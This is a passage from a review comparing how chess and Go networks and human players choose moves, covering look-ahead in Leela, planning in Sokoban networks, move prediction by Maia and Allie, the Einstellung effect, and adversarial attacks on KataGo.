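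In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, information about the rook move should affect its decision to play the knight move. At the output, the network scores each move using only the activations at the squares where the piece starts and lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network would also store information about later moves at those moves' starting and landing squares, so in this puzzle the square to examine is h4.

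Patching required a second version of each position with a small change, such as an extra pawn, that made the winning move wrong. The researchers generated many random changes and kept those that strongly affected the main network's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's, because a change that affected both might involve only a simple pattern.

Patching one square at a time showed which squares mattered at each stage of the network. In the early layers, the square with the altered piece necessarily mattered most, because nothing else differs between the two inputs. The third move's landing square became important in the middle layers, and the first move's landing square in the last layers. At layer 10, patching the third move's landing square lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average. Log odds are the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the move's probability,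 so a drop of 1.88 takes a move from 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Patching the most influential square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the two landing squares, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

Information about the third move has to reach the first move's square to affect the choice, and one attention head, L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12), moves much of it. Jenner and colleagues set to zero the single value that controls how much the first move's landing square receives from the third move's landing square. In more than 10 per cent of the puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 18 per cent. Removing the head's other 4,095 values together had a much smaller effect. The network has about 1.5 million attention values, so a large effect from one of them is unlikely to be an accident.

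The best evidence that the network represents the rook move as a later event, rather than only recognizing h4 as part of a familiar mating pattern, comes from heads that follow the movement of particular pieces. Jenner and colleagues found 22 heads that connect squares a knight's move apart, 27 that do the same for bishops and 29 for rooks. In puzzles with a longer winning line, they blocked information leaving the third move's landing square, but only in the heads for the piece that would move there. This left the third move itself intact and removed only information about what the piece would attack or defend after arriving. In 60 per cent of these puzzles, the log odds of the network's top move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or a random square, had little effect. The network's choice of move therefore depends on the consequences of a later move.

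The probe produced the most striking figure, but it is weaker evidence. Given the first move's landing square, the probe predicted the third move's landing square with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for a probe trained on a network with random weights. The difference shows that the probe relied on information the network had learned in training. But a trained network also represents attacks, pins and exposed kings, and a probe could use these to predict the third move even if the network never represented that move.

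Jenner and colleagues present the results as an existence proof. They chose puzzles where look-ahead seemed likely, so they can't say how often the network uses it in ordinary positions. They didn't describe the complete algorithm, and they tested only one line of play in each puzzle.

### Longer lines and alternatives

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested whether the same network looks further ahead and considers alternative lines. As with the third move, patching the landing square of the fifth move, which is the player's third turn, affected the choice of the first move in most types of five-move puzzle. The seventh move seems close to the limit, since a probe predicted its landing square with low accuracy, though still better than a probe on a random network.

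The effects depended heavily on which moves landed on the same squares. Cruz labelled each puzzle by its sequence of landing squares, so "112" means that the opponent captures on the square the player has just moved to, and the player then moves somewhere else, as in the knight sacrifice on g6. L12H12 mattered most in "112" puzzles, especially those that ended in checkmate. In "123" puzzles, where all three moves land on different squares, no single head made much difference. Another head, L12H17, mattered in some longer lines, mainly those without checkmate.

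The same dependence appeared later in a line. A future move had a strong effect when it followed a capture on the square of the player's previous move, whether at moves one to three or three to five. Cruz takes this as a sign of a general mechanism rather than separate rules for each distance. We would also expect this result from a pattern detector that responds to a sacrifice and recapture wherever they occur. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't determine whether the network is planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

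To test whether the network compares lines, Cruz selected 609 puzzles in which it gave a probability of about one half to each of two good first moves, each leading to a different third move. Weakening one line by patching the landing square of its third move often raised the probability of the other line's first move. The network therefore holds information about both continuations at once.

This is closer to search than Jenner and colleagues' result, but a network could produce it by scoring each first move separately. Move probabilities must add up to 1, so lowering one move's score raises the probabilities of the others. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* describes something similar in a later Leela network, where the computations supporting different candidate moves run largely in parallel. A player can compare several moves by scoring them side by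 side and picking the highest, without building a tree of replies to each one.

A tree search in chess also depends on the opponent's best reply, but patching showed no important role for the squares of the opponent's moves (the second and fourth), even though probes could read those moves from the activations. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in their puzzles may be too obvious to matter, or that hiding the opponent's best reply doesn't make the player's move look worse. The second explanation is plausible because a search that overlooked the best defence would still choose a sacrifice that wins against every defence. The result therefore leaves open whether the network uses replies, since these puzzles are poorly suited to detecting it.

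### Solutions lost at the output

A network can also represent the right continuation and still choose the wrong move. Sandmann and colleagues showed this in the same Leela network using the logit lens, which reads a network's provisional answer at each layer. They switched off all the layers after a chosen point and passed the activations from that point to the part that produces move probabilities. They then had the resulting versions of the network play one another, each always choosing its most probable move.

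| Read after | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Input, before any layer | 351 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
| Final layer | 2268 |

The network's preferred move can change from layer to layer. In one mate-in-two puzzle, the network ranked captures highest in the early layers, then checks around layer 9 and a quiet rook move at layer 12. Only the final output gave the highest probability to the winning knight sacrifice. In other puzzles, which Sandmann and colleagues call forgotten puzzles, the correct move ranked first at some middle or late layer and then lost that rank.

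They collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles using Jenner and colleagues' filters, except that the network's final output now had to be wrong. The network also had to give more than 50 per cent probability to each of the player's remaining moves once the correct first move had been played, so it could play the rest of the winning line. In 87.3 per cent of these puzzles the solution involves a sacrifice, and in 68.3 per cent the network plays a quiet move instead of the solution. Almost half end in checkmate, about half of those in two moves.

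Some of these solutions might have appeared in the middle layers by luck. Those layers favour checks and captures, and about three-quarters of the correct moves are checks, so they would sometimes pick the solution without looking ahead. Two findings count against luck as the main explanation. The signs of look-ahead are present, and in 63.4 per cent of the forgotten puzzles the correct move is still ranked first after the last layer's attention heads have finished. Only the final feed-forward step, a calculation applied to each square separately, is then left to displace it.

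Sandmann and colleagues repeated all three of Jenner's tests. The third move's landing square had an unusually large effect in the middle and late layers. In over a tenth of the puzzles, setting the same single value in L12H12 to zero cut the correct move's log odds by more than 1.5. A probe identified the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in puzzles the network solved. The interventions had somewhat smaller effects than in solved puzzles, partly because the network gave the correct move a lower probability to begin with.

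The tests don't show that look-ahead produced all of the lost solutions. Sandmann and colleagues removed the L12H12 value in the puzzles where patching gave signs of look-ahead and the correct move ranked first just before the last layer. The correct move lost first place in 29.9 per cent of these puzzles. In the rest it stayed first, so either other heads carried enough information or simpler patterns also favoured the move.

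### Steering towards risk

The quiet moves suggested that the last layers favour safety. To measure this, Sandmann and colleagues used terms from the evaluation formula of an older version of Stockfish, such as the player's king safety and the opponent's threats. For each layer, they calculated how much its preferred moves would change each term on average. If a layer gives a probability of 0.7 to a move that improves king safety by 10 points and 0.3 to one that reduces it by 20, the average change is 7 − 6 = +1. Early and middle layers favoured attacking moves, and later layers put more weight on protecting the king and reducing the opponent's threats.

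Sandmann and colleagues then tested whether this shift causes the failures. They used steering, which means adding a fixed set of numbers to the activations to push the output in a chosen direction. The most effective change, made at layer 13, reduced the weight on stopping the opponent's threats. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network then solved 519 that it had previously failed, but no longer solved 129 others. The same setting recovered 71.7 per cent of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles, which they had not used to choose the setting. Random changes of the same size helped far less.

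This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the failures. It is weaker evidence that steering simply uncovers a solution the network had already found, because the same change also solved 34.4 per cent of the general puzzles that no layer had solved. Puzzles reward forcing moves, so a push towards aggression should raise the score even when the network has not found the solution. In ordinary games most sacrifices are mistakes, and the final layer, which discards some winning sacrifices, also adds about 600 rating points.

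*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* reports a similar failure in the later network. White can checkmate immediately by capturing on h7 with the queen, but the network gives that move a probability of 28.8 per cent and a pawn capture 35.8 per cent. The paper attributes this to the network putting too much weight on a defensive consideration involving the pawn on g2. This is a single position, but it suggests that newer Leela networks have the same weakness.

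Miłosz and colleagues had argued that visit counts are not the ideal target for a network that plays alone, so Sandmann and colleagues checked whether training was at fault. They ran the search on every forgotten puzzle, with the settings used in training. On average, 93.1 per cent of its visits went to the correct move, which was the most visited move in 99.4 per cent of the puzzles. If these positions had come up in training, the target would have favoured the correct move in nearly all of them.

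They probably never came up, and the failures fit what amortization predicts for rare positions. Caution is a good rule in most games, but the network also applies it in positions where caution is wrong. Search can correct the mistake, sometimes with very little look-ahead. In 97 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, the network's estimate of the result is better after the correct move than after the move it chose, so looking one ply ahead at just those two moves would usually reverse the decision.

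Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in several Leela networks but ran the causal tests on only one. They don't know exactly how the network implements its preference for safety. Stockfish's terms are also stand-ins chosen by people, and the network may use features that match none of them.

### Planning without a search teacher

Studies of Sokoban suggest that networks can develop planning without learning from a search, although Leela's look-ahead might depend on having done so. Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid onto marked squares. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The networks learned by trial and error from rewards, without training targets from a search or an explicit model of how the game works.

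Their network has three layers, runs through them three times before each action, and keeps its activations from one action to the next. It can therefore develop a plan over several turns, whereas Leela's policy network starts afresh in every position.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, say that such a network plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. Using probes, they could predict from each square's activations whether a box would later leave that square and in which direction, and whether the player would step onto it and from which direction. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. When they made the player stand still for five turns,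 the predicted routes became more accurate.

To test whether the network acts on these plans, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one, then added numbers to the network's activations to mark the short route as unused and the long route as chosen. At the last layer, this made the player walk the long way in 98.8 per cent of attempts and push a box the long way in 80.6 per cent. Random changes of similar size succeeded in 27.8 and 4.1 per cent of attempts, respectively. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans was less exact, since it came from examples in which a planned route ran into an obstacle and the network replaced it with another.

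*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains how this happens in a network of the same design. The network has 96 channels, each a set of activations covering the whole grid, and the researchers found that 59 of them store planned movements in particular directions. Erasing what these 59 had carried over from earlier turns reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 reduced it by 10.5 per cent, and doing it to 37 randomly chosen planning channels reduced it by 41.3 per cent.

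The network's weights extend a route one square at a time. Where the route meets a wall, the activation becomes negative, and the same weights carry that negative value back along the squares and erase the route, leaving room for an alternative. If two routes for a box remain, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the connections responsible for this competition in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active. They found the same main mechanisms in four more networks they trained separately.

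These Sokoban networks come closer to search than anything shown in Leela, since they develop alternatives, discard bad ones and select among the rest. But their method suits Sokoban, where a route is a set of arrows on a map. The network can store several routes on one grid, and it usually picks the shorter one because that one connects first. In chess, each move changes what the other pieces can do and an opponent chooses every second move, so a network can't represent a full chess tree as arrows on a single board.

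Taufeeque and colleagues also found that earlier probes for the player's movement had relied partly on activations that correlate with the plan without causing it. Changing the directions those probes had found could alter the next action in only 20.7 per cent of cases, compared with 53.2 per cent for changing the planning channels directly. A probe that predicts a chess network's third move could have the same problem, so the patching and ablation results are stronger evidence of look-ahead than the probe's 92 per cent accuracy.

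### Many small rules

Arithmetic is a useful contrast because it has a reliable method that a language model could in principle have learned. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that several language models instead answer simple sums with a collection of rough rules.

Researchers used patching to find the parts of each model that matter for problems such as 226 − 68. In the model they studied most closely, these parts accounted for 96 per cent of its performance, and about 200 neurons (1.5 per cent) in each of the 16 later layers were enough for accurate answers. Most of these neurons respond to a simple numerical pattern. One becomes active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and makes all answers in that range slightly more likely.

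Together, a few such rules can identify an answer that none of them calculates alone. Suppose one rule favours numbers from 150 to 180, a second favours numbers ending in 8, and a third favours numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The first two leave 158, 168 and 178, and the third picks out 158, which is correct.

Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 per cent of the important neurons to a rule of this general kind. When they switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the problems it covered fell from about 95 per cent by an average of only 29 percentage points, because other rules still supported the right answer. They defined the types of rule themselves, and the models they studied read a number such as 226 as a single unit. A model that reads digits separately might use something more like the written method children learn.

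A probe could read the correct answer from the later layers of these models, just as one can read the third move from Leela's, so a successful probe doesn't show how the network reached its result. Leela's look-ahead, too, could consist of many rules, each linking a type of sacrifice to a type of follow-up. That would still be look-ahead in the sense used here if the network represents the follow-up and uses it to choose the sacrifice. It would be less general than a search, which can follow any legal sequence even when the arrangement of pieces is unfamiliar.

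Testing a network on unfamiliar positions is one way to tell how general its method is. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) reports that a network trained to imitate moves nearly always obeyed the rules in positions very unlike its training data. Its strategy adapted only partly to Chess960, which shuffles the pieces' starting squares, and to Horde, in which one side has a mass of pawns. The network also played worse than programs that search. It had clearly learned more than a list of positions, but small rules about individual pieces would also carry over to unfamiliar positions.

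The number of layers involved is a poor guide to whether a network looks ahead. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) examined an eight-layer network with an adjustable skill setting. At higher settings, the attention heads with the most influence on knight forks, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once, were in deeper layers. The additional processing could be following the fork to its consequences or combining more features of the current board.

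The patching and ablation experiments on Leela show that the network represents some future moves and uses them to choose the present one, at least in sharp positions with forced lines. They don't show that it performs a general tree search. Every position passes through the same 15 layers, so the network can't extend a line further when a position is difficult, and the seventh move seems to be near its limit. The evidence about alternative lines covers only pairs of short ones that the network rated about equally.

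There is still no evidence on whether the network represents replies that refute a move. In the puzzles studied so far, the player's best move works whatever the opponent does. A better test would use positions where a tempting sacrifice fails to one quiet defence. If the network rejects the sacrifice because it has represented that defence, then erasing the information at the square where the defending piece would land should make the network more likely to play the sacrifice. If the probability hardly changes in many such positions, the network is probably rejecting sacrifices of that kind by a general rule.

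## Comparisons of human and network play

Comparisons of people with networks must rely on evidence that both can produce, because researchers cannot erase the representation of one square in a grandmaster's brain to see whether the chosen move changes. Some studies compare moves to test whether a network behaves like a person. Others compare errors or knowledge of chess. A network can resemble people in one of these ways but not in the others.

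### Predicting people's moves

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young et al., 2020) trained networks, called Maia, to predict the move a person would play instead of the best move. Maia uses the same type of network as AlphaZero but learned from human games on Lichess. The paper trained nine versions, each on 12 million games between players in one 100-point rating band, from 1100 to 1900. It measured move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which the network's most probable move was the one the person had played. It excluded the first ten plies of each game, which players often know by heart, and moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock.

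Each version best predicted the moves of players rated at or just above the level it had trained on, with peak accuracies between 50.8 and 52.9 per cent. Ordinary engines were less accurate, with Stockfish matching between 33 and 41 per cent of moves, depending on its search depth and the players' ratings, and Leela at most 46 per cent. Limiting Stockfish's depth weakened it but didn't make its moves more human, as the strongest versions tested were the best at predicting players of almost every level, including weak ones. An engine can therefore lose as often as a club player does while making quite different moves.

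*Maia-2* (2024) describes a single network for all skill levels, trained on 169 million games. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) introduces Allie, which processes a game as a sequence of moves, much as a language model processes words. Maia-3 (Monroe and colleagues, 2026) uses the same design as the newest Leela networks. On the same 884,049 positions from blitz games, the original Maia predicted 51.6 per cent of moves, Maia-2 52.0, Allie 55.7 and Maia-3 57.1.

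Most recent progress has been in predicting strong players' moves. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) compared Maia-2 with two sizes of Maia-3 on the same positions from rapid games.

| Player's rating | Maia-2 (%) | Maia-3, 23 million weights (%) | Maia-3, 79 million weights (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900–1200 | 48.7 | 51.9 | 52.1 |
| 1500–1800 | 51.3 | 54.6 | 55.1 |
| 2100–2300 | 51.8 | 56.8 | 58.8 |
| 2500–2800 | 52.0 | 58.8 | 61.2 |
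| 2800 and above | 48.5 | 56.8 | 58.0 |

Maia-3 was trained only on blitz, so it may be at a slight disadvantage on rapid games. Its larger version gains almost nothing over the smaller one among the weakest players and about two percentage points among strong players. Monroe and colleagues suggest that weak players' moves are simple to model but inconsistent, so even a perfect model would soon reach a ceiling. Strong players are more consistent, but a network must learn more about chess to predict their moves. The drop above 2800 probably reflects a shortage of examples, because all games with an average rating above 2600 together contributed no more to training than a single 100-point band below that level.

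People's moves also depend on how the game reached the current position. When Monroe and colleagues gave a small version of Maia-3 the previous seven board positions as well as the current one, its accuracy at predicting human moves rose from 54.0 to 55.4 per cent. Going back 31 positions brought no further improvement. The best move hardly ever depends on earlier positions, but a person who has just started an attack is likely to continue it. The gain was largest for low-rated players, who may be more inclined to follow a plan after it has stopped being good.

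### Whether search improves the predictions

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that adding a tree search of only ten simulations made Maia 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate at predicting human moves. If people calculate before they move, adding search might have improved the predictions instead.

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, showed that the effect depends on how far the search may depart from the network's suggestions. In their version of Monte Carlo tree search, each move receives a bonus on top of its average result:

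bonus = c × p × √N / (n + 1)

Here p is the probability Maia assigns to the move, N is the number of simulations so far, n is the number of those that tried the move, and c is a setting chosen by the researchers. A large c keeps the search close to what people usually play. Suppose Maia assigns 0.6 to move A and 0.3 to move B, and the search rates B 0.1 higher on a scale from −1 to 1. After about 50 simulations with c = 5, A has roughly 29 visits and B has 16, so the program still predicts A. With c = 0.5, B has about 32 visits and A has 15, so it predicts B.

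Jacob and colleagues ran 50 simulations per move with several values of c. The table shows the accuracy of each Maia network on players of the rating it was trained on.

| Players' rating | Network alone (%) | Best setting of c (%) | c = 0.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 51.1 | 51.3 | 47.4 |
| 1500 | 52.4 | 52.9 | 50.1 |
| 1900 | 53.2 | 54.3 | 52.4 |

A restrained search improved predictions of players' moves at every level, by 0.2 percentage points for players rated 1100 and 1.1 for those rated 1900. A freer search made predictions worse, especially for weak players, who often miss what it finds. The best value of c was also lower for the strongest group, so their moves responded more to small differences in value. Search helped even more when a network trained on weaker players was used to predict stronger players' moves. In that respect, the effect of a little search on a network's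 moves resembles the difference between weak and strong players' moves.

Allie shows the same pattern at higher ratings. Adding search to its network improved its move predictions only for players rated about 2300 or higher, and raised its overall accuracy from 55.7 to 55.9 per cent.

Carlson found much larger gains among elite players by using search differently. His program, Matilda, takes Maia-3's 16 most probable moves, has Stockfish score each one, and learns how far those scores should change the probabilities. For blitz players rated above 3000 on Lichess, accuracy rose from 60.1 to 66.1 per cent. To separate the effect of the scores from that of extra training, Carlson also trained two otherwise identical versions of the model on a subset of the data, only one of which received the scores. The scores reduced the prediction loss, which is high when a model gives little probability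 to the move played, by 2.3 per cent for players in the 2800s, 5.1 per cent in the 2900s and 9.6 per cent above 3000.

These figures provide little evidence about weaker players. Most of Matilda's positions from players below 2800 had no engine scores, so the small gains for those players don't show that they calculate less. Carlson's parallel experiment in Go included weaker players. Search scores made almost no difference to predictions of strong amateurs' moves, but they reduced the loss by about 2 per cent for professionals. The gain was similar for professional games from 2014–15 and from 2025, so it can't be due only to professionals memorizing the moves of modern programs.

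Carlson attributes the gain to the deep checking of a few candidate moves that de Groot described. The best evidence for this comes from positions where Maia-3's top move was at least a pawn worse than the best one. Players rated above 2800 avoided the mistake 69 per cent of the time, and those above 3000 did so 83 per cent of the time. But Stockfish scores measure only how good the moves are, so a player who recognizes good moves better than Maia-3 does would produce the same gain without calculating. Maia-3 is also least reliable for players of this strength.

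Undetected cheating could also contribute, because players who secretly consult an engine are easier to predict from an engine's scores. Carlson removed engine accounts and known cheats, which supplied between 76 and 98 per cent of the raw data above a rating of 3000. This left 105 players in the test.

### Why the right prediction can come from a different process

Very different systems predict human moves about equally well. On the same test as Allie, the language model GPT-3.5 matched 53.7 per cent of human moves, more than the original Maia, although OpenAI hadn't designed it to play chess. Leela, which had learned entirely from self-play, matched up to 46 per cent. Many positions have one natural move, such as recapturing a piece, that any competent method will find.

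Like the network trained on four-in-a-row games, Maia may have learned the results of people's calculation. If a player spends two minutes calculating and then sacrifices a knight, the training data contain only the sacrifice. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) points out that Maia doesn't explicitly model the cognitive processes behind human decisions. Its accuracy therefore can't show whether players rely on recognition or on search.

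Comparing playing strength can show differences between networks and people that move-prediction accuracy does not. Jacob and colleagues report that the Maia network trained on players rated 1900 to 1999 plays below their average level except in bullet, where each player has only a minute or two for the whole game. This suggests that the network imitates these players' quick choices better than the moves they choose when they have time to think. The weakest Maia networks, by contrast, can outplay the people they imitate, because each person makes different mistakes and a network that always picks the most common move avoids many of them.

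Zhang and colleagues found an even clearer separation between accuracy and strength. Allie predicts how long a person would think before moving, and its predictions correlate at 0.697 with people's actual times. In one version, the predicted time sets the number of simulations, so a position with a prediction of ten seconds gets five times as much search as one with a prediction of two. Another version runs 50 simulations on every move, which matches the first version's average. The researchers estimated each program's strength from games against people on Lichess.

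| Version of Allie | Rating against 1100-rated players | Rating against 2500-rated players |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 1134 | 2136 |
| Equal search for every move | 1180 | 2318 |
| More search where people think longer | 1196 | 2528 |

Against the strongest opponents, search raised Allie's performance by almost 400 points. About half of that gain came from searching more in positions where people spend more time. Both versions with search had virtually the same move-matching accuracy, only 0.2 percentage points above that of the network alone. Most moves in a game are easy enough that every version agrees on them, but a few difficult moves decide the result. Accuracy averaged over all moves therefore can't show whether a program handles the difficult ones as a person does.

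### Familiar solutions that block better ones

Errors can distinguish processes that usually produce the same move. In people, one of the best-studied errors is the Einstellung effect, in which a familiar solution prevents someone from finding a better one. (*Einstellung* is a German word for a mental set.)

The masters Saariluoma studied seem to have shown this effect when they chose a familiar checkmate over a shorter one, but their choices alone do not establish the cause. They might have seen both mates and preferred the one they trusted, which would not be a mistake in a game because any forced mate wins.

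*Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) used eye movements to find out what chess players were considering. Expert players were asked to find the quickest win in a position that contained two mates. One was a smothered mate, a well-known pattern in which a knight checkmates a king surrounded by its own pieces. The other was shorter but less familiar. After seeing the smothered mate, the players said they were looking for something faster, but their eyes kept returning to the squares involved in the mate they had already found. When the researchers changed the position slightly so that the smothered mate no longer worked, players of similar strength could find the shorter one. The first group was evidently able to find it too, but the smothered mate kept drawing their attention away.

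*Inflexibility of Experts*, a companion paper by Bilalić and his co-authors from the same year, found that a familiar solution reduced experts' performance to about that of players three standard deviations (some 600 rating points) weaker. The strongest players were less susceptible. The positions were designed to mislead, so the figure doesn't mean that experts lose 600 points' worth of skill in ordinary games.

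In *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, Sheridan and Reingold (2013) recorded the eye movements of experts and novices solving problems where the familiar move and the best move were in different parts of the board. When the familiar move was good but not best, players who chose it kept looking at it throughout, while some experts gradually turned their attention away and found the better move. When the familiar move was a blunder, every expert and most novices rejected it. The first idea therefore doesn't block all further thought. It is most dangerous when it passes the player's check, because nothing then prompts a search for an alternative.

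Leela's policy network can make a mistake that looks similar. Sandmann and colleagues showed that it sometimes finds a winning move in its middle layers and replaces it with a safer one before the output. In both cases, a habit that works in most positions blocks a better solution. But the players in the 2008 experiment looked in the wrong place for many seconds and apparently never found the shorter mate, whereas the network computes enough to rank the right move first before its last layers override that ranking, all within a single pass.

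The two failures should also have different remedies. A player who keeps looking at the same squares gains little from more time, but changing the position to remove the familiar idea helps at once. Leela's failure can be corrected without changing the position, because even a brief outside search usually shows that the rejected move is better.

Giving networks the same two-mate positions would be a more direct comparison, but their choice of move alone wouldn't be enough to interpret the result. Ruoss and colleagues' network learned to predict only the chance of winning, which is 100 per cent for both mates. Its training gave it no reason to prefer the shorter mate, so choosing the smothered mate wouldn't be an Einstellung effect.

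### Unusual positions in Go

Researchers built the Einstellung positions to exploit a known human weakness, and others have used a computer to look for weaknesses in strong Go programs. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, an open-source Go program that uses AlphaZero's combination of a network and search. Their program won most of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings. It won by steering the game into unusual arrangements in which KataGo failed to detect that a large group of its own stones was in danger, not by playing Go well in general. A strong amateur on the team learned the method and won repeatedly without a computer's help.

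KataGo was searching in these games, so search doesn't always correct a network's mistakes. This is probably because the search uses the same network to evaluate the positions where its lines stop. If the network evaluates a doomed group as safe, searching several moves ahead only reaches more positions that it evaluates wrongly, until the capture is too close to prevent.

Later defences helped only partly. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024): training the program on the kind of position that had caused it trouble, training it against a series of new attackers, and replacing its network with one of a different design. Some of the defended programs resisted the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all of them, mostly with variations of the same idea. The defended programs had apparently learned to handle particular examples better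 than the general principle behind them.

In Go, a group's safety in a race to capture depends largely on how many empty points adjoin it. A competent amateur can count these points, slowly, even if the group's shape is unfamiliar. KataGo's network seems instead to have learned an estimate that works for the shapes that arise in its own games but fails on some unfamiliar ones, as amortization predicts.

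People can also change how they play after one bad experience. A professional who lost a large group this way would watch for the same danger in the next game. A program with fixed weights repeats the misjudgement every time it reaches the position, so an opponent can rely on that mistake.

People, like networks, sometimes fail to generalize. Masters lose most of their advantage in recall on random boards, and experts miss short checkmates when a familiar one is available. The Go attackers also played a great many games to find a weakness in an opponent that never adapted. No grandmaster has faced an opponent trained this way, so people may have blind spots that nobody has looked for as thoroughly.

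### Shared concepts and new ones

A network might play differently from people and still represent the same features of a position. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) tested this by probing different layers, at different stages of training, for concepts that people use, such as material, king safety and threats. The probes detected many of these concepts and were generally more accurate later in training, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game.

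AlphaZero and human players sometimes acquired chess knowledge in different ways. McGrath and colleagues compared the openings that AlphaZero preferred during training with the history of human play. In the historical records, early players mostly began by advancing the king's pawn two squares, and later generations used a wider range of first moves. AlphaZero began with a wide range of first moves and narrowed it as training progressed.

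"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" mainly shows what chess knowledge the network contains, not how the network uses it. Its probes tested for a list of human concepts chosen in advance, so they could confirm that AlphaZero had these concepts but couldn't discover others.

Monroe and colleagues worked in the other direction, training a program to break down the activity of two middle layers of Maia-3 into 8,192 features. They then looked for the positions and squares that activated each feature most. Many features matched familiar tactics, such as forks and pins, and became active on the squares involved. Some made sense only after the researchers looked at individual squares. But Maia-3 learned from human games, so finding human concepts in it is less surprising than finding them in AlphaZero.

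If AlphaZero also has useful concepts that people lack, experts should be able to learn from them. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for such concepts in AlphaZero's activations. They kept those that were unlike the patterns found in human games and that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples. Four grandmasters then each chose moves in a set of positions, studied AlphaZero's choices in examples of the same concepts, and chose moves in new positions.

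All four grandmasters chose AlphaZero's move more often after the lesson, though some improved much more than others. This is promising evidence that a person can learn from a network using only a small number of examples. But four players and a limited number of positions are too few to establish how large the benefit is. Some of the improvement could come from familiarity with AlphaZero's style, such as learning to expect a quiet move where a grandmaster would normally attack. To show that the concepts made them better players, researchers would have to measure their results in later games.

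The grandmasters also had to work out the ideas from positions and moves, because AlphaZero can't describe them in words. Human players can usually give reasons for their moves, although those reasons may leave out much of what led to the choice.

### Likenesses and differences

The quickest human choices are the closest counterpart to a policy network's single pass, but even these begin with selective looking, whereas the network receives all 64 squares at once. *Expert vs. novice differences in the detection of relevant information* describes an experiment by Charness and colleagues in which players with an average rating of 2238 looked more at the pieces relevant to the best move than players averaging 1786. The difference appeared within the first five fixations, the brief pauses between eye movements.

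The table compares a skilled player, who can go on to calculate, with a policy network that has no outside search.

| | Skilled player | Policy network in one pass | Alike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of training | Own games and calculations, teachers, books and other people's games | Results of search, as in Leela, or people's moves, as in Maia | Partly |
| Speed | A first idea within seconds, then as much thought as the clock allows | A fixed amount of computation for every position | For first ideas |
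| Look-ahead | About five plies on average for masters in Gobet's replication, and much more in hard positions | Some future moves in forced lines, with no general tree search shown | Partly |
| Error pattern | A good familiar idea directs attention away from a better one | A general preference can override a rare solution, and the same error recurs until retraining | In result, not in cause |
| Deciding to think longer | Can do so, and often does where calculation pays | Cannot do so; an outside program has to add search, as in Allie | No |
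| Ability to explain | Can give reasons, which may be incomplete or wrong | Gives only probabilities, so researchers have to find and label its concepts | No |
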